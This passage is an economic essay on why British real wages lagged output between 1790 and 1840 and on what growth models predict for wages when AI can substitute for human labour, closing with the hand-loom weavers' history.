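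## Why wages lagged output: scarce capital, population growth and dear food

According to Crafts's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by about 20% between 1790 and 1830, while the purchasing power of wages rose by less than 5%. Historians disagree about the cause. Allen argues that the new technology needed more capital than Britain had, so profits rose and wages did not. Others point to the fastest population growth in the country's history, or to the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and tariffs, which made food expensive. Only some of these causes could recur, because a new technology might make capital scarce again, but the wars were unrelated to mechanization.

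### Allen's model

Allen treats Britain as an economy that produces a single good, which people either consume or invest. Output depends on labour, capital and land:

Y = f(AL, K, T)

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is the capital stock and T is the area of farmland. A is an index of technical progress. It multiplies L, so if A doubles, each worker does the work of two. Economists call this labour-augmenting progress and call AL "effective labour".

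Capital includes houses, streets and canals as well as machines. About 2.4% of it wears out each year, and investment adds to what remains. The money for investment comes only from owners of property, since household budgets from the period show that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimated that landowners saved 13.8% of their rents and capitalists 19.6% of their profits:

investment = (0.138 × rents) + (0.196 × profits)

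Growth therefore depends on who receives the income. If £10 million a year moves from workers to capitalists, investment rises by almost £2 million a year.

Finally, employers pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. The wage then depends on how much capital and land each worker has to work with, and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can substitute capital for labour. At 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, such as one driver per cart. Above 1, they can easily replace one with the other.

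Allen put the elasticity at about 0.2 in 1810, which is very low. One reason is that most trades had no choice of technique. In the 1760s weavers used similar looms in England, where labour was expensive, and in India, where it was cheap. The power loom later gave manufacturers a choice, but few industries had such inventions. The other reason is that much of the country's investment went into things other than machines, such as city housing. Allen (2005) explained in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* that Arkwright's spinning machines moved production from cottages to cities, which had to be built, and new mill workers needed somewhere to live whether wages were high or low.

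### How progress can lower the wage

A hypothetical district has 100 weavers and 100 looms, and each loom needs one weaver. Then an improvement lets each weaver mind two looms. The 100 weavers now compete for 50 jobs, so pay falls and the loom owners gain. Once the owners have built another 100 looms, there is work for all 100 weavers again, and each produces twice as much as before.

A simplified version of Allen's model, without land, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose technical progress raises A by 1% while capital and the number of workers stay the same. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution.

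1. Each worker supplies 1% more effective labour. By itself, this would raise the wage by 1%.
2. Capital per unit of effective labour falls by 1%. By the definition of σ, the pay of a unit of effective labour then falls by 1/σ per cent relative to the return on a unit of capital.
3. Part of that change is a loss to labour and part is a gain to capital. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the loss and the gain cancel out when weighted by each side's share of income. Pay per unit of effective labour must therefore fall by capital's share divided by σ.

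Putting the steps together gives the effect on the wage of 1% more progress:

percentage change in wage = 1 − (capital's share ÷ σ)

Bouscasse and colleagues derive the same ratio, with land in place of capital, for how much the wage falls when the number of workers grows by 1%.

Allen estimates that capital's share in 1800 was about 0.26. With σ at 0.2, the formula gives 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, so the wage falls by 0.3%, while output rises by 0.74% and profits by 3.7%. The wage falls whenever σ is smaller than capital's share. If σ were 0.5, the wage would rise by 0.48%, and if it were 1, by 0.74%, the same as output.

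The loss in steps 2 and 3 occurs only because capital stands still. If capital also grows by 1%, each unit of effective labour has as much capital as before, and the wage rises by the full 1%. A more general version allows everything to grow at once:

wage growth = a − (capital's share ÷ σ) × (a + n − k)

Here a is the growth rate of technical progress, n is the growth rate of the workforce and k is the growth rate of capital. The last bracket measures how fast capital is falling behind effective labour.

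### How the pause ended

In Allen's account, the pause began when technical progress accelerated around 1800. Capital became scarce, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved a constant fraction of their growing income, so investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. The pause ended once there was enough capital for the new technology.

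The table shows this sequence in annual growth rates. The rates of technical progress are Allen's, and those for workers and capital are the ones Crafts uses. The last column applies the general formula with capital's share fixed at 0.26 and σ at 0.2.

| Period | Workers | Technical progress | Effective labour | Capital | Wage, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
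| 1800–1830 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Between 1800 and 1830, capital grew 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than effective labour, so by 1830 each unit of effective labour had about a quarter less capital. After 1830, capital grew slightly faster than effective labour. In Allen's data, the real wage grew by 0.39% a year from 1760 to 1800, not at all from 1800 to 1830, and by 0.86% a year from 1830 to 1860. The formula puts the periods in the right order but predicts a recovery about twice as fast as the actual one, partly because it leaves out the growing shortage of land.

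The economist Arthur Lewis had already described a similar two-stage pattern in 1954, but with a different cause. In Lewis's model, poor countries have so many underused farm workers that factories can hire as many as they like at a subsistence wage, and pay rises only when this reserve runs out. Allen thinks Britain does not fit this model because only 36% of its workforce was in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80% in the countries Lewis had in mind, and its wages were among the highest in the world.

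### What Allen fitted and what he tested

The data were too sparse to estimate the model statistically, because historians had calculated real GDP for only a handful of years before 1860. Allen therefore calibrated it, choosing numbers that made the model reproduce certain facts:

- **Income shares in two years.** Allen set labour's share at 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, and capital's at 10% and 32%. The low elasticity of substitution comes from these figures.
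- **Output.** The growth rates of A are whatever makes the model's GDP match actual GDP in the benchmark years.
- **Saving.** The two saving rates come from historical investment and income shares for 1770 to 1913. Allen lowered the capitalists' rate for the 1760s and 1770s, which improved the fit.

The model uses historical figures for the size of the workforce and the area of farmland. Allen used no information about how income was divided in the years between 1770 and 1860, or after 1860, except to estimate the saving rates. The model still produces a flat wage in the early nineteenth century, a rise starting at about the right time, and a profit rate that doubles between 1800 and 1840. Its errors are larger after 1860, but it reproduces the broad pattern.

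The model succeeds for the years before 1860, but by less than the number of matching series suggests, because only the timing of wages and the path of rents are independent tests. The model's output and workforce are correct by construction, so if it gets the wage right, it must also get labour's share right. Profits are what remains after wages and rents, so matching them adds no further test.

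The result is also not very sensitive to the data Allen used. The 2005 version started from quite different income shares, with labour's falling from 53% to 47% and capital's rising from 28% to 43%, and it fitted about as well. Allen also recalibrated the 2009 model to Gregory Clark's much more optimistic wage series, in which wages still pause, but less, and it worked almost as well as before. Because the model can reproduce either history, it shows that scarce capital could have held wages back but doesn't establish whether it did, or by how much.

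The acceleration in technical progress may also be overstated, because Allen did not adjust for the longer working year. He acknowledges that some of the measured rise in productivity may come from people working harder.

### Removing one cause at a time

Allen used the model to simulate British history with one cause removed. In the first experiment, productivity keeps growing at its slow pre-industrial rate, and as a result the economy doesn't grow and inequality doesn't change.

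In the second experiment, the population stays constant while technology advances as it really did. The pause disappears, output per worker and the wage rise almost together, and income shares hardly move. *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) reports that Allen's result implies a real wage 46% above its 1780 level by 1840. The general formula shows that the pause disappears because, without new workers, effective labour would have grown by 1.3% a year after 1800, and existing savings could have equipped it. Instead, Britain had to house and equip roughly two million additional workers by 1830 while also paying for the new machines.

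Population growth alone did not cause the pause in this model. Britain's population grew as fast after 1860 as before, but wages rose because saving had caught up by then.

In the 2005 paper, Allen ran a related experiment on the causes of growth. He varied investment and technical progress separately, setting each at either its actual rate or its low rate of about 1760, and let population grow as it actually did.

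| Investment | Technical progress | Output per worker in 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | £28.8 |
| Low | Actual | £33.0 |
| Actual | Slow | £35.8 |
| Actual | Actual | about £61 |

Without faster progress or higher investment, output per worker would have fallen from about £34 in 1760, as more people shared the same land. Faster progress alone accounts for 13% of the difference between the first row and the last, and higher investment alone for 22%. The remaining 65% appears only when both happen together, because the elasticity of substitution is low. The second row is less reliable because the model breaks down after 1840 in that run, with extra workers reducing total output.

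### More people on the same land

Population growth can also lower wages without any shortage of capital. When more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less to the harvest. Bouscasse and colleagues explain the pause this way, and say explicitly that their explanation doesn't require most of the gains from technology to have gone to capital.

Their estimates imply that 1% more workers lowered the wage by 0.70% before industrialization and by about 0.45% by 1860, even after the stock of capital had adjusted. They attribute the change to coal, which needs very little land compared with firewood and draught animals. Coal supplied 61% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1750 and 92% in 1850.

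Crafts also used a 0.7% fall in real wages for each 1% of extra population to estimate that growth of 1.13% a year, the rate from 1770 to 1820, would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the older economy. The population ended up about 35% larger than it would have been at the fastest growth rate that economy could absorb without a fall in wages, and 0.7 × 35% is about 25%. Multiplication slightly overstates the effect of so large a change, and compounding gives a fall of 19%.

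Crafts and Mills studied the same question with data on annual earnings, births and deaths from 1570 to 1850. They estimated that the population could grow by 0.4% a year before 1760, and by 1.5% a year afterwards, without reducing wages. In the late eighteenth century people began to marry younger, fewer stayed single, and smallpox and typhus killed fewer people. They calculated that without these changes, real earnings would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15%, and would have been 93% higher by 1840. The rise in births did more to hold wages down than the fall in deaths.

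The direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. In this later paper, Crafts and Mills estimate that before 1760, a 1% larger population lowered wages by about 3.2%, over four times the figure Crafts used for the estimate of a quarter. They say the data never allow a precise estimate. When they combined this figure with actual population growth and removed the Industrial Revolution, they calculated that wages in 1840 would have been 12% of their 1780 level. They don't consider this realistic, since people would have starved, emigrated or had fewer children long before then.

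Economists also disagree about whether population growth was a separate cause. Crafts and Mills treat most of it as a shock from outside the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues find that if people worked as many extra days as Humphries and Weisdorf believe, higher family incomes can explain most of the rise in population between 1740 and 1860. Some historians think couples married younger because more of them lived on wages and no longer had to wait for a farm or a workshop. If so, industrialization held wages back partly by encouraging people to have children sooner.

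The main wage series used by Bouscasse and colleagues, Clark's for unskilled building workers, is flat in the eighteenth century and rises sharply after 1800. Their results therefore explain little about the decades that Allen considers central to the pause.

Regional differences show that population growth alone did not determine wages. Between 1770 and 1840, according to Crafts and Mills, Lancashire's population grew by about 370% and farm labourers' real wages there rose by 23%. In rural Dorset, the population grew by only 80%, but their real wages fell by 25%. These figures are rough and use national prices. Lancashire's population also grew partly because its higher wages attracted many migrants. Still, a county with mills and mines could absorb far more people than one with only farms.

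### Wars, harvests and the Corn Laws

A third group of explanations attributes the pause to bad luck and bad policy. In 1976 Joel Mokyr and Eugene Savin argued that poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars had raised food prices and held back real wages in the early nineteenth century. Jeffrey Williamson added the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain that Parliament imposed in 1815, as peace was about to bring back foreign supplies. In this view, wages recovered when the bad luck ended, and cheap American grain helped after 1870.

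Food prices explain some of the worst years. Crafts and Mills's simulation follows actual earnings fairly closely except in 1800, when the price of grain shot up. War may also have contributed to the shortage of capital that Allen describes. Williamson argued that heavy government borrowing to fight France reduced private investment. Crafts disagreed, and attributed Britain's slow growth to the difficulty of improving technology across the whole economy at once.

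War and weather don't explain why the pause lasted so long. In Crafts's table, the consumption wage rose by only about 4% between 1810 and 1830, although the fighting ended in 1815. For these later years, the argument about dear food depends on the Corn Laws, whose effect seems to have been small. In *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, Irwin and Chepeliev (2020) modelled their repeal using a detailed picture of the 1841 economy. In their model, landowners' income fell by about 3 to 5% and workers gained slightly. Because poorer people spent a larger share of their income on food, the bottom 90% of earners came out ahead. But the country as a whole gained almost nothing, because less favourable prices for British exports relative to imports offset the benefits of freer trade.

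Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker grew about 13% more than the consumption wage. A slight gain from repealing the Corn Laws would not have closed that gap. The duties may have hurt workers more in years when foreign grain was especially cheap, which a model of 1841 doesn't capture. Still, the consumption wage rose by 11% in the 1830s, while the duties were in force.

Allen goes further and suggests that such events were incidental, because a model without them fits so well. But the model includes neither food prices nor trade, so it can't measure their effects, and its good fit doesn't rule out other explanations.

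### If labour's share did not fall

Wages lag in Allen's model because income moves from workers to owners of capital. If labour's share held steady, as Crafts's estimates indicate, much of what the model was built to explain did not happen.

The first difficulty is that Allen compared the model with the consumption wage. The model has only one good, so its wage is an amount of that good and should be compared with the product wage. Between 1800 and 1830, when the model's wage is flat, the product wage in Crafts's table rose by 19%, faster than the 10% rise in output per worker.

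Crafts's profit rates don't fit the scarce-capital explanation either. If capital had become scarce after 1800, its return should have risen. It doubles in Allen's figures, but in Crafts's it falls from 15.3% in 1800 to 14.1% in 1830 and 12.9% in 1850.

Allen inferred the low elasticity of substitution from the change in income shares, so it also loses its main support. We would expect a steady labour share if the elasticity were close to 1, and in that case progress raises the wage even when capital does not grow. The share could also stay steady with a low elasticity if capital kept up with effective labour, but then no shortage of capital would hold wages down.

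Finally, the model needs a larger flow of property income to pay for investment. On Crafts's figures, however, rents and profits together rose only from 39% of national income in 1770 to 40% in 1860. Investment rose from about 6% of GDP to about 10% over roughly the same period, so owners must have increased their saving from around 15% of their income to around 25%. Part of the increase came from income moving from landowners to capitalists, who saved more. But with Allen's own saving rates, this shift raises investment only from 6.4% of GDP to 7.3%. Either property owners became thriftier for some other reason, or Crafts's estimates of profits are too low.

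Crafts's figures still show a lag in what workers could buy. This lag must come from prices, because food and housing did not become cheap as manufactured goods did. A fast-growing population on a fixed area of land would keep food and housing expensive for decades, and wars and bad harvests would raise prices further for a few years at a time. For the period after 1800, this explanation fits the evidence better than scarce capital does.

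The evidence for Allen's mechanism is stronger before 1800. From 1770 to 1800 the product wage rose by only 4% while output per worker rose by 14%, and Crafts's estimate of the profit rate rose from 9.8% to 15.3%, as we would expect if capital were scarce. But technical progress was still slow in those years, and capital was growing almost as fast as effective labour, so it is unclear what would have made capital scarce.

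## What growth models say about wages when AI can do the work

Steam engines and power looms needed people to run them, so in Allen's account building more of them eventually raised wages. AI may instead supply the labour itself. A system that answers customers' questions is capital, but it affects the pay of customer service staff much as an influx of new applicants would.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed models of how AI could affect growth and wages. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, growth would speed up dramatically and labour's share of income would fall. The average wage could rise or fall, because labour would get a smaller share of a much larger output. The direction depends on assumptions about returns to scale, natural resources and the kind of technology people invent.

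### AI as extra labour

A formula from Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, shows how AI could lower wages. Their "robots" include AI software as well as machines. If a robot can replace a worker perfectly, the formula reduces to:

percentage change in wage = (capital's share ÷ σ) × (growth of other capital − growth of effective labour)

Effective labour is the work of people and AI added together. "Other capital" means the buildings, vehicles and equipment that both use. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between other capital and effective labour.

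Suppose capital's share is 0.4, σ is 0.8, and AI adds 10% to effective labour:

- if other capital stays fixed: 0.4 ÷ 0.8 × (0% − 10%) = −5%
- if other capital also grows by 10%: 0.4 ÷ 0.8 × (10% − 10%) = 0%

In the first case, output rises by about 6% while the wage falls by 5%. In the second, investment has fully caught up, but the wage has only returned to its starting level.

In Allen's model, 10% technical progress would have raised the wage by 10% once capital caught up, because workers themselves become more productive and earn the extra pay. When AI does the extra work, its owners receive the income, so for workers this kind of AI resembles population growth more than technical progress. With Allen's figures for Britain in 1800, 10% more labour from AI would lower the wage by 13% while capital is fixed, compared with a 3% fall from 10% technical progress.

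### Why the price of AI caps pay

No employer will keep paying a person much more than an AI system costs for the same work. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of bookkeeping costs $15, bookkeepers can't earn more than about $15 an hour, however rich the rest of the economy becomes.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute". In the long run:

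highest possible wage = value of one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

Output keeps growing as companies build more computers, but the cap does not rise with it. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero.

The cap need not be low, because compute has other valuable uses and so never becomes free. Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and rebuilt the old economy there, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If the AI economy paid them less than that, moving them would increase total output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as its resources allow. So it must pay them at least their old wages.

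This proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and equipment, and AI companies might outbid it for them. That is why Restrepo finds no fall in total pay, while total pay can fall in the previous example, which uses the formula from Berg and colleagues. In that formula, people and AI compete to use a limited stock of other capital.

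Even in Restrepo's model, pay falls in some trades. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually, and pay in each trade slips for a while as people move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and each advance depends on a better algorithm, companies adopt the algorithm immediately and pay can drop suddenly. In *Discussion* (2026), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian consider this contrast between gradual and sudden adjustment one of the important extensions in Restrepo's paper, though they describe the world the paper depicts as possible and radical.

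### Models with a temporary dip

Berg and colleagues assume that workers spend everything they earn and that only owners of capital save. In their first simulation, robots can compete for every task but replace people imperfectly, with an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.5. Robots become three times as productive, with most of the improvement arriving in the first fifteen years. Wages then follow this course:

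1. Robots earn high returns, so owners move investment away from other capital, which shrinks by 4% in five years.
2. People compete with more robots for less equipment, and the wage falls.
3. The robots also make buildings and equipment more profitable, so investment in them recovers. Their stock passes its starting level in year 14.
4. The wage returns to its starting level in year 20 and eventually rises 24% above it. Output rises by 71%, and labour's share falls from 61% to 44%.

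The second version of the model addresses optimists' likely objection that robots can't do everything by reserving some tasks for people, who can switch to them without retraining. In the main case, reserving these tasks lengthens the low-wage period to 27 years, because displaced workers crowd into them. At its lowest, the wage is 5.3% below its starting level. If the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is 5 instead of 2.5, the period lasts 38 years and the wage falls by 20.6%. Varying the other assumptions gives periods of 12 to 51 years, apart from one case in which the wage never falls.

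The closer robots are to being perfect substitutes for workers, the longer wages take to recover. In one simulation, recovery takes 142 years when the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 10. With perfect substitution, the wage never recovers and ends up 13.4% lower, while the income of capital owners grows without limit.

These losses are small compared with the gains to owners. In the first simulation, the government could keep workers' incomes at their starting level while wages fell, with transfers that peak at 2.7% of GDP in the sixth year.

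A newer model reaches a temporary dip by another route. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, treat AI as something that people build, and divide workers into three groups:

- **Substitutable workers**, such as routine coders and translators, do work that AI can also do. Some can also help build AI, for instance by testing it.
- **Complementary workers**, such as software architects, build AI and also work elsewhere.
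- **Other workers**, such as nurses and managers, use AI but neither compete with it nor build it.

Substitutable workers earn what AI costs for the same work, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Complementary workers' pay rises faster than output, and other workers' pay rises in line with it. The transition ends when all substitutable workers have moved into building AI. From then on they receive a constant share of output, and their pay rises again.

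In Jackson and Kanik's illustrative case, each group starts with a third of national income, and substitutable workers receive half of what companies spend on building AI. Solving the model with these numbers gives a 45% fall in these workers' pay by the end of the transition, although output has risen by 10%. Their share of output has halved, so output must double from its original level before their pay recovers. That takes 35 years if output grows by 2% a year, or about 10 years if it grows by 7%.

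The same calculation gives a general rule:

output needed for recovery = original output ÷ substitutable workers' share of AI-building costs

If these workers receive only a quarter of the spending on AI, output must quadruple. If they can't help build AI at all, their pay keeps falling. The model also assumes that AI never takes over the work of building AI. If AI did take over that work, the jobs that end the dip would disappear too.

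### What happens if AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by how much computing each requires, and assume that AI takes over those that require the least first. Each advance pushes pay up by raising output, which increases demand for the work that only people can do, but also pushes pay down by moving people into a smaller range of tasks.

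People remain scarcer than capital, and earn more for it, as long as:

capital per worker > automated tasks ÷ remaining tasks

With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until AI can do 10 of every 11 tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with the same capital per worker, wages rise until AI can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85% as that share grows from 83% to 91%. Rising pay early on would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe, as it was for Britain's weavers in the 1790s.

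Korinek and Suh simulated four paths:

| Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

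With the model's parameters, a collapse cuts wages by nearly two thirds. If AI can do every task, the loss is permanent, even with output growing by 18% a year. After a burst of automation, the economy eventually builds enough capital to make labor scarce again. But wages start recovering from about a third of their original level, so the dip lasts longer than nine years.

The typical household in Korinek and Suh's model earns wages and owns capital, so it can become richer while its wage collapses. Workers in Berg and colleagues' model own no capital, which is closer to the truth for people who depend on their pay.

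If AI also speeds up research, faster technical progress raises the return to every input, including labour. Wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. But if 10% of income goes to owners of a natural resource whose supply can't grow, such as a mineral, wages peak after about ten years, even on the slow path in the first row of the table.

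None of these simulations is a forecast of when automation will happen. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a related framework to 2026 through 2030 and adds the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. The other two assume substantial and extreme change, respectively. Because the scenarios cover only five years, they could show a dip beginning but not whether it would last a generation.

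### Models in which pay does not fall

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds about 3.03. The paper assumes a value of 2, so wages rise. This seems to contradict Berg and colleagues, whose wages fall at an elasticity of 2.5, but both results come from the same condition. Better AI lowers the wage at first when:

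elasticity between AI and people > σ ÷ capital's share

σ is again the elasticity between labour and other capital. Yango uses a production function in which σ is always 1 and sets capital's share at 0.33, which gives a threshold of 3.03. Berg and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and capital's share at 0.35, which gives about 1.4.

Yango calls 2 a cautious choice for the elasticity between AI and people, because most studies of capital and labour find values between 0.4 and 0.7. But those studies mostly concern ordinary capital, so they are better evidence about σ than about AI. If σ were 0.5, Yango's threshold would be about 1.5, so an elasticity of 2 would make wages fall. Data on past information technology don't settle the elasticity between AI and people either. Berg and colleagues obtained 2.13 from one dataset and cite another calculation from the same data that reached 3.3, and AI may replace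 people more easily than earlier computers did. Yango also studies a temporary improvement in AI, which is a much smaller change than transformative AI.

*Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries it covers. When capital is plentiful, shifting work from labour to capital can raise output by a larger percentage than labour's share falls, so the average wage rises. For the United States, the paper estimates that reducing labour's share by 1%, for instance from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. It attributes about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

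The result requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). It also requires that technology causes the fall in labour's share. If the share falls instead because companies use market power to keep more of their revenue, wages fall.

A less obvious assumption lies in how the paper measures capital. In the simplest version of its model, where the elasticity between capital and labour is 1, a 1% fall in labour's share changes the wage by:

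labour's share × ln(capital per hour of work) − 1 per cent

If labour's share is 0.6 and capital is $200 per hour of work, the wage rises by 2.2%. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, it is 0.2 per hour, which has a negative logarithm, so the wage falls by 2.0% even though the economy is unchanged. Choosing a unit amounts to assuming how much capital it takes to replace an hour of work. AI could change that amount greatly, so the estimate is weak evidence about transformative AI.

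### Which assumptions produce which outcome

| Effect on pay | Model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | Yango | AI replaces people only moderately well, and other capital can replace labour fairly easily |
| No fall on average | *Resolving the automation paradox* | Capital is plentiful, and markets are competitive |
| No fall in total, but losses in some trades | Restrepo | Only labour and compute are scarce |
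| A dip of a decade or more | Korinek and Suh, burst of automation | Many tasks remain beyond AI, and capital grows quickly |
| A dip of 12 years to more than a century | Berg and colleagues, imperfect substitution | AI competes closely with people, and other capital grows slowly |
| A dip until output has doubled or more | Jackson and Kanik | Replaceable workers can get jobs building AI |
| A permanent fall | Berg and colleagues, perfect substitution; Korinek and Suh, full automation | AI can replace people completely |

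In the models, pay doesn't fall if AI is a poor substitute for people and falls permanently if AI is a perfect one, so a generation-long dip requires something in between. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes AI that can do most of the work people did in 2016 at roughly the same cost. This implies that AI would be a close substitute for people across much of the economy, and in that case the models tend to produce long dips or permanent falls in pay. Pay could still hold up if enough valuable work remained that only people could do, or if other capital grew unusually fast.

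### How today's conditions compare with Britain's

Between 1800 and 1830 Britain's workforce grew by about 1.3% a year, and the country had to house and equip the new workers. Rich countries no longer face that pressure. Yango cites figures showing that the American fertility rate fell to 1.62 children per woman in 2023, well below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable without immigration. About 17% of Americans were 65 or older in 2022, and that share may reach 23% by 2050.

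Ageing also helps supply capital. British workers in Allen's model save nothing, but in Yango's model people who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which increases the capital stock and eventually raises wages.

AI could cancel the benefit of slower population growth. The American workforce is about 170 million people, so AI that took on the work of another 2.2 million people each year would expand effective labour as fast as population growth did in early nineteenth-century Britain. Worker shortages also encourage companies to automate. Yango notes that the countries with the most retired people per worker also have the most robots per worker.

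Britain took decades to raise investment from about 6% of GDP to 10 or 11%. Investment in AI is rising much faster. According to Yango's sources, private AI investment in the United States was about $286 billion in 2025, roughly 1% of GDP. Spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and the quality-adjusted quantity of AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

The effect of fast investment on wages depends on what companies build. British investment paid for houses, mills and machines that employed people. A data centre can instead supply AI labour that competes with them. If it also draws money, builders and electricity away from other projects, other capital grows more slowly, as it does in the first years of Berg and colleagues' simulation.

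AI output is growing so fast that this could quickly become important. Suppose AI does work equal to 0.1% of what people do. After a year of 2,000% growth it does 2.1%, so effective labour has increased by only 2%. Another year at the same rate would add over 40%, and the stock of buildings and equipment could not grow nearly that fast. In practice, not all AI output could replace human work, and shortages would slow its growth, but a small effect on wages so far is still weak evidence about later years.

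Korinek and Suh expect chips and the factories that make them to limit AI in the short run. A chip shortage helps workers who compete with AI by keeping the price of AI high. It also gives other investment time to catch up, which makes Restrepo's gradual transition more likely than the abrupt one. But chip factories can expand, so the protection is temporary.

A power shortage would have more mixed effects. It would also slow AI, but ordinary businesses and households need the same electricity. If AI companies can pay more for it, the shortage could lower other workers' productivity and raise their bills.

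Equipment shortages could also recreate something like the scarcity of capital that Allen describes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once human thinking is no longer essential to production, growth will depend on the supply of physical capital, such as computers and robots. The share of output going to AI may rise sharply before that limit takes effect. How far it rises depends partly on how much of the equipment designed for people AI can also operate. Once equipment is scarce, its owners would earn high returns, as British capitalists did in Allen's account. More investment would lower those returns, but it would raise wages only if people still had work to do with the new equipment.

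Most of these models have a single final good, so they can't show what happens when some prices fall and others rise. Such uneven price changes seem to have been the main reason living standards lagged behind output in Britain after 1800, when cotton cloth became cheap but food and housing did not. AI could similarly make software, legal advice and entertainment cheap without making homes or electricity cheaper.

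Suppose a worker's money wage stays the same. Goods and services that AI makes cheaper take up 60% of the household budget, and their prices fall by 20%. Housing and energy take up the other 40%, and become 30% more expensive:

cost of living = (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 1.3) = 1.00

The household can buy no more than before, even though AI has made most of its purchases a fifth cheaper. A poorer household that spends more than 40% on housing and energy is worse off. Higher energy prices should encourage companies to build more power stations, but land near well-paid jobs is much harder to supply. So housing is more likely than energy to hold back living standards for a generation, unless cities allow denser building or people can earn as much elsewhere.

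## Displaced workers: hand-loom weavers and occupations exposed to AI

A new technology can ruin a trade without lowering average pay. Britain's hand-loom weavers, who mostly wove cotton cloth at home, are the best-known example. According to Crafts, their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence (23 shillings) in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Pay had been falling for years by then, and the number of weavers dropped to 43,000 by 1850.

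### How cheap yarn enriched the weavers

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that new machines cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and to 300 by about 1795. People still had to weave the extra yarn by hand, so weavers became scarce as the industry grew very fast. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% thirty years later.

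A beginner could learn weaving quickly and set up a loom at home for little money, and the whole family could help. Young children wound bobbins, while older ones checked the cloth for faults or worked a second loom. Thousands of people joined the trade, including many former spinners. By some accounts, a weaver in these years could earn 40 shillings for four days' work.

Cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but then stopped resisting them, because anyone the machines displaced could find work in weaving. Many economists of the time concluded that new machinery would be just as painless in other trades.

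### Why weavers' pay collapsed

Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so weavers' earnings could fall quickly. The statistician George Wood estimated in 1910 that a hand-loom weaver's average weekly pay dropped from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Cotton factory workers earned a little over 120 pence in both years. After adjusting for prices, weavers' pay fell by more than half.

Before 1820, hand-loom weavers were probably competing mostly with other weavers, whom the earlier boom had drawn into the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse to the power loom, but judging by their own figures, it probably wasn't yet the main cause. In the first decade of the century, a power loom worked hardly faster than a handloom, and Britain still had only 14,150 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of three hand weavers, they replaced about 42,000 people, fewer than the 56,000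 the hand-loom trade had gained since 1806.

The power loom did its worst damage after 1820. By the mid-1820s it was up to 7½ times as fast as a handloom, and one boy could mind two. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. Wood's estimates of employment show how long the hand-loom trade stayed crowded:

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
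| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |

Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a weaving family of six had nearly 47 shillings a week left in 1814 after paying for loom repairs, rent and similar costs. In 1833 it had less than 8 shillings. Food became cheaper after the war with France ended in 1815, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. Weavers also worked much longer for this money, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

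Some of this evidence comes from parliamentary inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate. But historians have found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers.

### Why people stayed in a dying trade

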